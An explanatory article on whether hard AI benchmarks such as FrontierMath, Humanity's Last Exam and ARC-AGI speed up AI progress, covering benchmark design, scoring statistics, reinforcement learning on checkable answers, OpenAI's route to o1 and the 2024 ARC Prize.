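# Whether hard AI benchmarks such as FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI speed up AI progress

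## How a benchmark could speed up AI progress

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Models now get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks, and several groups have built new ones that the best models at the time failed almost completely. Some people who worry about dangerous AI object to these hard tests because they think a prestigious target helps companies make their models more capable sooner. The benchmarks' builders mostly answer that governments and the public need to know what AI can do.

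The dispute centres on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The project received money from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has access to most of the problems and solutions it paid for. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, each with an answer that a program can check.

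The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. The benchmark has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from ecology to Biblical Hebrew (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. The ARC Prize foundation now maintains it and says its mission is to guide researchers towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn any skill a human can). The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples. The third, from 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions.

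### Building and scoring a test

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters in many small steps to bring the model's output closer to what the developers want. To evaluate the model, developers keep the parameters fixed and mark its answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save during training so they can return to it or evaluate it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which covers a small model with a public training run, evaluated the checkpoint from step 80,957, after the model had processed 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

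Makers of hard benchmarks have specialists write questions, then discard those that existing models can solve. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to write such questions. The models failed about 13,000 questions, and two rounds of human review led to the final 2,500. The models' low scores at launch, between 2.7% and 13.4%, were therefore partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

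A benchmark has to be marked automatically if it is to be run often. On FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run code, and must then submit a short Python function that returns its answer. The score is the share of problems answered correctly. The problem writers choose large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers, so that a blind guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. The answer key can still be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so older scores are not exactly comparable with newer ones.

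Keeping test questions secret also matters, because a model that saw them during training may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems, which researchers call overfitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up the classical remedy as splitting the data in two, letting developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranking the models on the other part. Questions or answers that a benchmark's makers keep from developers for this reason are called a held-out set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 private tasks for a prize competition and 100 "semi-private" tasks. The organisers do not publish the semi-private tasks, but they send them to companies' servers to score closed models.

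### A score to steer by

A benchmark could speed up AI progress by guiding daily development work. A laboratory must choose its training data, the proportions of each kind and many technical settings, but it cannot afford a full-size training run for every option. Its engineers instead train small or short versions, score each one on the same benchmarks, keep the change that raised the score and start the next round from there, a process called hill-climbing. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes such a set-up with 43 benchmark tasks. One group is used for decisions on models with under a billion parameters, and another for decisions about the final run. The team keeps four further benchmarks out of this process to check whether it is merely fitting the model to the tests used in development.

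A laboratory can hill-climb on a benchmark, repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score, only if it can run the benchmark whenever it likes. If an outside evaluator holds the questions and scores each finished model once, the score comes too late to guide that model's development. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath troubled critics largely because it could make hill-climbing possible.

The more questions a benchmark has, the smaller the improvements developers can use it to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers might have written. On that assumption, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured score and the model's true score on the whole pool, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

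On a test with 300 questions, about the size of FrontierMath, a model that solves 2% gets 6 right, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A model that solves 25% gets 75 right, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. If developers compare two models that each score about 25% in independent runs, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant once it exceeds two standard errors, so the scores must differ by about 7 points, or 21 questions. A developer who tries a new mix of data and gains 3 points learns very little from that one comparison.

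Near zero, the standard error is smaller in points but much larger relative to the score. Suppose a change raises the 2% model's score by half, from 6 right answers to 9. That one-point gain is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.3 points. The new model would need about 15 right answers, two and a half times the old model's total, for the gain to exceed two standard errors. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a developer would learn a lot from a success on a very hard problem, but should expect a failure and learn nothing from it.

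The same near-zero score makes a very good headline. Readers don't need error bars to understand that the best models fail 98 problems in 100, and a later jump from 2% to 25% amounts to almost nine standard errors. A very hard benchmark is thus least useful for daily work when it is new and its failure rate makes news. Small improvements become easier to detect as scores climb. If an improvement multiplies the odds of solving each question by a fixed factor, it stands out about three times as clearly at 25% as at 2%, and most clearly at 50%. Above that, improvements become harder to detect again until the test is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a clear case of saturation.

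Developers can count some gaps smaller than 7 points if they give both models the same questions and compare the results question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this comparison cancels part of the luck in which questions the makers chose. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the error of the paired difference is about equal to one model's own error. In the example that error is 2.5 points, so the smallest gap that counts falls from 7 points to about 5.

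Running a benchmark repeatedly reduces the noise in its scores. Wang compared two training variants that started from the same checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of about 2. When he averaged over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors. A few hundred questions can therefore guide development, but repeated runs can take a lot of compute. FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens per problem, so one pass through its 295 main problems could use nearly 300 million. Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, which would usually be enough to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points. By this measure, Humanity's Last Exam is a better guide for development than FrontierMath. It has 2,500 questions, so two independent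 runs scoring around 25% need to differ by only about 2.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Questions that train the model

Developers can also use a benchmark to train models through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. A reward is verifiable when it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes the method. The model answers a set of questions, and a program checks each answer, giving a fixed reward for a correct one and nothing for a wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the rewarded answers.

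If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, its average reward is 0.25. Common versions of the method shift the rewards so that they average zero, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, which gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an attempt receives the same reward, whether it belongs to a sound step or a lucky one, so the signal is crude and the method needs many problems. If all eight attempts fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing. A problem that the model solves once in fifty tries would produce at least one right answer in only about 15% of such rounds, so questions far beyond a model's reach are poor training material, much as they are poor steering material. The method is powerful on problems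 within the model's reach. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) cites findings that, at large scale, the method leads models to reason at greater length before they answer and to solve more complex problems.

Besiroglu and colleagues chose mathematics for FrontierMath partly because a program can rigorously verify the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also needs answers that a program can check, so a question format that suits automatic marking also suits automatic training. A laboratory could in principle train on the benchmark's own questions, but a few hundred questions make a small training set, and training on them would make the laboratory's benchmark scores unreliable.

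Developers could gain more by copying a benchmark's format. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes a loop in which a developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains on the resulting reasoning and repeats, up to millions of tasks. The foundation believes that something like this has happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or by intent. Keeping some tasks secret gives only weak protection, because if they resemble the public tasks, generated tasks can come very close to them.

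### A goal in public view

A benchmark can also serve as a public goal, even if no laboratory can see the questions. The builder announces a test that eminent people call extremely difficult, along with a score near zero, and the press reports the gap. The first company to close part of that gap can claim to be ahead in a way that customers, investors and job applicants understand, which gives its managers a reason to put staff and computing power on the problem.

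Benchmarks have a well-established influence on academic research. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they began as a tool for funding decisions and became the dominant way of coordinating machine-learning research around shared problems, and researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath, describes how a harder goal replaced the first one. Models scored 2% at launch, which felt reassuring, and people expected them to stay under 5% for years. Within months they had reached 10 to 25%, and the organisers moved on to a harder tier. Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a benchmark from attracting developers' effort in this way. It may even attract more, since a score on questions that no developer could have seen carries more prestige. This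 route is also the hardest to document, because companies seldom publish why they put people on a project.

### Three different claims

The claim that a benchmark "speeds up AI" may mean that scores on that benchmark rise sooner than they otherwise would. This is the easiest version to believe and the least alarming, since some of the gain may be overfitting. Hardt notes that critics cite Goodhart's law, that a statistical measure loses its value once people compete on it. However, there is evidence that gains sometimes generalize. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that improvements on the benchmarks the Allen Institute's team used to guide development largely carried over to benchmarks it had held out, though these were ordinary tests well within the model's abilities.

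A second meaning is redirection, where effort moves from one research problem to another. If a laboratory shifts ten people from translation to mathematics because FrontierMath is prestigious, its models get better at mathematics and perhaps worse at translation than they would have been. Overall progress may then be faster, slower or much the same. Hardt reports a long-standing complaint that benchmarks narrow researchers' aims and stifle more creative work, in which case redirection would slow progress. Redirection would speed it up if work on the favoured problem gave models skills they use everywhere, and much of the disagreement about mathematics and reasoning tests is over whether it does.

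A benchmark speeds up AI progress if AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without it. Establishing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if laboratories had used other tests or written their own, which nobody can observe. A rise from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath does not show that the benchmark sped up progress, because the same model might have appeared on the same day without it.

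Safety researchers use the term capability externality for an unintended speed-up of AI capabilities caused by work with another purpose. The term fits the tests from Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, which present them as a way to inform scientists, policymakers and the public. It fits ARC Prize poorly, because its purpose is to advance AI. A builder may also accept that a test speeds up AI and still defend it on the ground that the information is worth more than the time lost to faster progress. Judging that defence requires an estimate of the time lost, which cannot be drawn from higher scores or a shift of staff alone.

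## 2021 to September 2024: why laboratories chose mathematics

Laboratories were testing language models on mathematics years before FrontierMath. Models at first failed the hardest of the standard tests almost completely, but by September 2024 the best ones had nearly mastered them. Several of the researchers who raised the scores have explained what they were trying to do.

### Two sets of school problems

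In 2019 Google DeepMind released its Mathematics Dataset, with well over 100 million computer-generated questions at the level of a bright schoolchild. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that some models scored about 35% right away. Others, including OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, struggled because they guessed an answer immediately instead of working through the steps.

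Two benchmarks from 2021 tested multi-step reasoning more directly. One was GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil can solve in two to eight steps. In one problem, the solver must add a class of 120 students to two classes that are each an eighth of that size, which gives 120 + 2 × 15 = 150. The arithmetic is easy, but a model that answers without working through the steps will often get it wrong.

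MATH, from a group led by Dan Hendrycks at the University of California, Berkeley, is much harder. Its 12,500 problems come from high-school competitions. According to Skuse, an average PhD student in computer science scores about 40%, and the best models of 2021 scored about 5%.

Models soon scored above 90% on both benchmarks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, about a year and a half after the benchmark came out. MATH took longer, but OpenAI's o1 model solved 94.8% of its problems in September 2024. When Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, published the first results of Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, he said that the best model had scored under 10% on MATH in 2021 and that few people had predicted scores above 90% three years later. He concluded that nobody can predict how quickly models will advance.

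Developers also trained models on questions from these benchmarks. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had added questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the model's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, though they made up a tiny fraction of the total. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K therefore partly reflects training on similar questions.

The fast progress that surprised Hendrycks fits two explanations equally well. MATH may have drawn extra effort to contest mathematics, or forecasters may have underestimated how fast models in general would improve. The history of work inside OpenAI helps distinguish between them.

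### MathGen and the road to o1

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, and worked on MathGen, a team that taught models to solve high-school competition problems. In TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025), he says the team worked on mathematical reasoning because the models "weren't very good at" it at the time.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, describes the underlying weakness of early language models. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but they need scratch paper. Early models had nothing like it and had to answer at once. Researchers found that models did better if they first wrote out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This depended on large models that had already learned to imitate worked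 solutions. But imitation had a limit, because most published text contains finished results and very little of the thinking behind them.

To improve on imitation, developers needed a way to tell good chains of thought from bad ones. In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, OpenAI's researchers trained a second model, a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The main model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the one the verifier rated highest. The verifier learned from attempts that the researchers had marked right or wrong, so the method depended on problems with known answers.

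Lightman and his colleagues took this further in May 2023 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A final answer is a crude guide to the steps behind it, so they had people label about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions to MATH problems, then trained a verifier to score each step. Using this verifier to choose among many attempts, they solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% using a verifier trained only on final answers. To get enough training material, they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set, leaving 500 for evaluation.

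Step-by-step marking required solutions written as chains of thought and a great deal of human labour. The team used the verifier's scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to retrain the model that wrote them.

That kind of retraining was central to the next advance. In 2023 OpenAI combined a large language model, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each answer, in a project that staff first called Q* and later Strawberry. TechCrunch notes that none of these elements was new. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to improve its chain of thought. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when it was stuck.

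Soon after the release, Lightman described the turning point in a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The team had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics. One day a model trained with the new method outscored them all on the mathematics tests, and its chains of thought included remarks that it had gone wrong and should step back. Lightman had doubted that a program predicting one token at a time would ever do this. Noam Brown said that the team had long discussed how to produce this backtracking, and that it emerged almost unprompted once they let the model think for longer.

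OpenAI has not published the details of o1's rewards, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included step-level scores. But it did test o1 with a verifier, as in the earlier work. On the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

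Other companies soon adopted the approach. McGrew says Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within months, and he expected every laboratory to focus on reasoning in 2025. Reinforcement learning also gave laboratories another way to use computing power. By late 2024, according to TechCrunch, several were getting diminishing returns from their usual method of training ever larger models on ever more text.

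### Ready-made tests

Three common explanations for why this work began with mathematics are that good benchmarks already existed, that a program can check the answers, and that laboratories expected the skill to carry over to coding, science and paid products. All three may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

The dates only loosely support the idea that benchmarks led laboratories to choose mathematics. McGrew says OpenAI was beginning to experiment with extra computing time per answer in 2020 and started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021, the year GSM8K and MATH came out. But OpenAI wrote GSM8K itself, which suggests that it was already interested in mathematics. Good tests also existed in other fields. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, covers 57 subjects, including law and history, so the supply of tests cannot explain why a team like MathGen worked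 on mathematics in particular.

Work on mathematics also did not slow down when a benchmark became too easy. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown recalls that the standard test went from GSM8K to MATH, then AIME, then the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The last two are contests for school students that existed long before language models. MATH's problems also came from competitions, so a laboratory without MATH could have collected similar ones itself, though this would have taken time. MATH therefore probably sped up progress modestly at most.

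Benchmarks still helped the work win support. Lightman's confidence came partly from a score on a mathematics test. OpenAI then had to divert staff and computing power to o1, and TechCrunch reports that researchers at the company won such resources by demonstrating results. Lightman said the company agreed to push on "when we showed the evidence." Demonstrating results is easier with a test that everyone in the company accepts, whoever wrote it.

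The o1 team also wanted more tests. In the autumn of 2024, shortly before FrontierMath appeared, Ilge Akkaya, another of its members, told Sequoia Capital that one obstacle to giving models more thinking time was knowing what to test them on. The team was looking for evaluations where extra computing power would produce better results. Her remark is some of the clearest evidence that a hard new benchmark met a need inside a laboratory, but it concerns measurement, and she did not say that the lack of such a benchmark was holding up development.

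### Answers that a program can check

If automatic checking attracted laboratories to mathematics, they should have moved early into fields where a program can mark the answer and made their largest gains there. They should also have struggled with tasks that require judgement.

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, spoke at a discussion OpenAI held with the mathematician Terence Tao in October 2023, eleven months before o1 (OpenAI, 2023). He said that the supply of existing text was limiting further growth in language models, whereas mathematics offered an "infinite playground", especially in formal languages, where a program can check whether an argument is logically sound. His remark deserves more weight than later recollections because he made it before the method's public success. Around the same time, he became the leader of a team that worked on what became o1.

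Google DeepMind took a different technical route to mathematics that relied even more on checking. Its AlphaProof system paired a language model with reinforcement learning on problems in a formal language. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, after people had translated the problems into formal language by hand. Two companies with different methods had both applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, which is easier to explain by a property of mathematics than by any particular benchmark.

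The results OpenAI published with o1 show a similar pattern. The figures below are for a single attempt, except the programming rating, which comes from simulated contests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
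| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gains were large in mathematics, programming and physics and small on MMLU, where GPT-4o had left less room for improvement. In a separate comparison, people strongly preferred the answers of o1-preview, an early version, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. A year later, TechCrunch found that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, also worked best in fields where results can be checked, such as coding, and struggled in subjective ones. Lightman called this a data problem and said he was excited by research on training models for less verifiable tasks.

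Brown gave a slightly different reason for o1's strength in science and mathematics. He said that in these subjects it is often much easier to recognise a correct solution than to find one. A person with enough time could solve a Sudoku by trying possibilities, because a finished grid is easy to check. However, more time to think would not help someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan.

A program with an answer key can mark a question about the capital of Bhutan, so the question could supply a verifiable reward, but a model that doesn't know the answer can't work it out by reasoning. Competition mathematics is attractive because a computer can usually mark the final number and a model can catch many of its own errors on the way there. GPQA gives some support to this distinction between questions that are easy to mark and questions that reasoning can solve. All its questions are multiple-choice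 and equally easy to mark, yet o1 gained 33 points in physics and only 8 in biology. However, the biology part has only about 20 questions, so its score has a standard error of around 11 points.

Automatic checking explains why laboratories chose mathematics better than it explains when they did. Mathematical answers were as easy to check in 2015 as in 2022. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and in 2021 the best models solved about one MATH problem in twenty. At the 2023 discussion, a participant pointed out that a program can learn the board game Go by improving a little at a time against slightly better opponents, whereas mathematical problems seem to require bigger leaps. School and contest problems partly avoid this difficulty, because they range from arithmetic to olympiad level in fairly small steps. GSM8K and MATH provided several of those steps in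 a convenient form, which is probably how they helped training most.

Ease of checking also cannot explain a preference for mathematics over programming, since a computer can check a program by running it. OpenAI pursued both. After training o1, it trained a version further on programming, which raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807.

### Skills that carry over to other work

A company that expects mathematical skill to transfer should treat mathematics as a means to something else, use methods that apply outside it, and keep investing after its models saturate the mathematics tests. OpenAI's staff have described their work this way. TechCrunch reports that soon after the 2023 breakthrough, the company set up a team called "Agents" to develop the method, aiming for systems that could complete complex tasks of any kind. Lightman called the models' reasoning "a proxy" for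 building powerful tools that many people would find useful.

The evidence that training on mathematics improved models in other subjects is much weaker. McGrew says that working on mathematics also makes a model better at legal reasoning, but he gives no figures. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subject areas. Because the company has not published o1's mix of training problems, outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement came from mathematics rather than from training on other subjects. The improvement from extra programming practice suggests that transfer was incomplete.

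The researchers were cautious in 2024. Akkaya said that watching the model hit an obstacle in a mathematics problem and try something else made her hope the habit would generalise, but she didn't know whether it would. Lightman said the model was already better than he was at mathematics but not as good at software engineering, his actual job. If skill at contest problems carried over fully, that gap should have been small.

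Sébastien Bubeck made the fullest case for transfer in April 2026, when he and his OpenAI colleague Ernest Ryu appeared in the company's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* Bubeck is a mathematician who had taught at Princeton and worked at Microsoft before joining OpenAI. The host, Andrew Mayne, introduced the subject as why "you need math to reach AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and The Decoder ran a similar headline, *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, but Bubeck's own claim was more modest.

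Bubeck said mathematics had been "the perfect benchmark" for following the progress of models over four years, because everyone agrees on what a question is asking and, below research level, on whether the answer is correct. He thought that use was now largely exhausted. He also argued that mathematics teaches a general skill. Solving a hard problem requires long and consistent thought, and a single mistake invalidates the argument, so a model that can do it must notice and correct its own errors, which would be useful in any field. He compared this with schools, which teach mathematics to many people who will never use most of it, partly to train them in logical thinking.

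Bubeck said that OpenAI was "hoping" for this transfer, and he cited no experiment that isolates it. A laboratory could in principle test for it by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on mathematics and one on a mixture of other checkable tasks, and comparing them on work that neither had practised. Without such a comparison, the argument explains why OpenAI invested in mathematics but does not show whether the investment made its models more capable in general.

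Later in the episode he gave a simpler explanation for why mathematics seemed to be ahead. He said that OpenAI applies its general training techniques to everything, and that progress appears first in mathematics partly because it is so easy to measure there. He expected the same progress in all the sciences.

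## June 2024 to January 2025: the ARC Prize and its stated aim of speeding progress

François Chollet argued that mathematics tests could not show whether a machine was intelligent. He called one such test, GSM8K, a "memorization benchmark", because a model can pass it by storing common solution patterns and filling in new numbers. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered more than $1 million in prizes for progress on ARC, the set of grid puzzles Chollet had published in 2019. They said they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner.

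### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a task, and developers can raise it as high as they like with enough data or hand-written rules. A chess program built this way can beat any human and still be unable to play another game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew beforehand, how much it practised and how much the test differs from what it practised on.

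The paper describes this as a loop. A task presents a situation, such as a chess position, and the system produces a "skill program" that responds to it. The task returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to write a better program. After enough rounds, the program must handle new situations. Leaving out weights and averages, the system's credit for reaching a given skill level is the difficulty of generalising to the task, divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. So if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a task, the one that needed ten examples counts as more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

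Chollet thinks it makes no sense to measure intelligence in absolute terms, so he chose human intelligence as the standard. For a fair comparison, his test should rely only on knowledge that all people share from early childhood. His list of this knowledge comes from a theory in developmental psychology and covers objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He excludes language, arrows and concepts such as "cat" because people have to learn them.

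He presented this as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, welcomes the definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may tie intelligence so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that the test measures only skill at those puzzles. If so, a prize for solving them might produce better puzzle solvers without bringing general AI closer.

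### A puzzle, step by step

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the correct output, and then a new input to transform. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett describes one whose rule is to copy the pink squares and add a yellow one wherever it would turn an L-shape into a 2 × 2 square. On very small grids, with P for pink and Y for yellow, a puzzle with this rule could look like this:

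```
     Example 1               Example 2               Test
 input      output       input      output       input      output
. . . .    . . . .      P P . .    P P . .      . . . .       ?
. P . .    . P Y .      . P . .    Y P . .      . . P P
. P P .    . P P .      . . . .    . . . .      . . P .
. . . .    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .      . . . .
```

In the first example the pink squares stay where they are and a yellow one appears. Several rules would explain this, such as "put yellow to the right of the top pink square". The second example rules out that rule, because the yellow square appears at the lower left. The rule "complete the square" fits both examples. In the test grid the missing corner is at the lower right, so the solver adds one yellow square in the third row and fourth column and changes nothing else.

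Most people find such puzzles easy, and Chollet said that average people scored about 85%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, objected that the participants came from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and might not be typical, and he wanted someone to repeat the test. Language models scored far lower, rising from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Patel suggested that models might simply have trouble reading grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that the format was not the obstacle, because a model trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them. He said models failed because they could not look up the rules for puzzles that were not in their training data.

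### The terms of the prize

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that most people in AI barely knew of the ARC-AGI puzzles until the new prize money appeared. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a first competition in 2020 offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks.

Chollet explained this to Patel by saying that a benchmark becomes popular when it is already fairly tractable, because one group makes a breakthrough and others then try to beat it. Nobody had made that first breakthrough on ARC. He also said the big laboratories had tried the puzzles, done badly and published nothing. If he is right, very low scores can deter researchers as easily as attract them, and a hard benchmark may need money or publicity to change what they work on.

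In the launch post of 11 June 2024, ARC Prize (2024) gave three goals:

1. Increase the number of people working on frontier AGI research.
2. Popularise an objective measure of progress towards AGI.
3. Solve ARC-AGI and learn something new about the nature of intelligence.

The main award was $500,000 for the first team to solve 85% of 100 private tasks, and smaller awards went to the year's best scores and papers. In September the organisers raised the main award to $600,000, and their *3 month update* (ARC Prize, 2024) reported that people had begun asking how each new language model did on the puzzles.

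Contestants submitted programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Each program had twelve hours on a single P100, an older Nvidia chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle. It had no internet access, so it could not use GPT-4o or any other model that runs only on its owner's servers. This was the most common complaint about the rules, according to ARC Prize's *day 1 update* (2024). The organisers answered that the limit was meant to reward efficiency, which followed from Chollet's definition. They also opened a second leaderboard for commercial models, with a spending limit of $10,000 per entry.

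Winners had to publish their code. Knoop said the organisers would spend each winter sharing the best methods so that everyone could start the next year's contest from the same point. If a company beat the benchmark in private, the main award would stay open until someone published a solution that others could reproduce.

The organisers also worked hard to publicise the contest. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Greg Kamradt, who ran the competition, describes podcasts, blog posts, visits to leading university AI departments, and a dashboard that tracked how people came to the contest.

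### Why the founders wanted to speed things up

The launch post said that "AGI progress has stalled" and gave two reasons. The first was that language models had taken over the field's money and staff. In 2023, investors put over $20 billion into companies that the founders did not regard as working on general AI, and Google DeepMind had moved many researchers onto its Gemini models. The second was that laboratories had stopped publishing. OpenAI's GPT-4 report contained no technical details, and Google's Gemini report did not explain how the model handled very long texts. The founders pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of years of published work on machine translation by many teams.

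Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" because it ended the habit of open publication and set off a rush into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. As evidence, he said progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

Chollet was giving his impression as someone who was there, and he offered no calculation to support it. The claim also depends on what counts as progress. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop in Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, had used language models intensively for three years and thought their progress in reasoning was unmistakable. Later events don't fit well with the claim about secrecy, since OpenAI never published how it trained o1, yet its main competitors had reasoning models of their own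 within months.

Chollet told Patel that the prize's goal "is to accelerate progress towards AGI". Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* quotes the prize's website on its aim to "redirect more AI research focus" towards designs that might lead to AGI, and to stop breakthroughs from becoming trade secrets. Hackett describes the prize as a high-stakes game built around Chollet's preferred research agenda. That is a fair description of a contest meant to move people from one line of work to another, and the founders would probably accept most of it. They want progress to be both faster and open, and they already believe that a benchmark can help achieve this.

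### The methods that won in 2024

By the time the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries, according to the winners' announcement (ARC Prize, 2024). The best score on the private tasks had risen from 33% to 55.5%. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain is a little over three standard errors of the difference, too large for luck in the choice of tasks to explain.

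The teams may still have fitted their programs to the private tasks to some extent, because each entry returned a score they could use to improve the next one. ARC Prize (2025) changed how Kaggle reported scores in the following year's contest to reduce this. It also required teams to publish their code before receiving an official score on the private tasks. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but could not win because it had kept its code private. First prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

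The most successful new method was test-time training. Normally a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Jack Cole, whose approach led the field when the prize launched, first trained a small model on millions of computer-generated puzzles in the ARC style. For each test puzzle, he then briefly trained a copy of the model on that puzzle's own examples and used the copy to produce the answer. The L-shape puzzle has only two worked examples, but a team can make many more from them by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, which leaves most rules intact. Chollet said that without the extra training on each puzzle, Cole's approach would score only 1 or 2%.

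This method fits Chollet's definition, because the model learns something new from a handful of examples. But it begins with millions of practice puzzles, and Chollet had told Patel that it would be cheating to generate so many puzzles that some were bound to resemble the hidden ones. He pointed out that a five-year-old needs no such practice. The contest's score counted only the share of puzzles solved, so it could not separate success that came from learning on the spot from success that came from practice.

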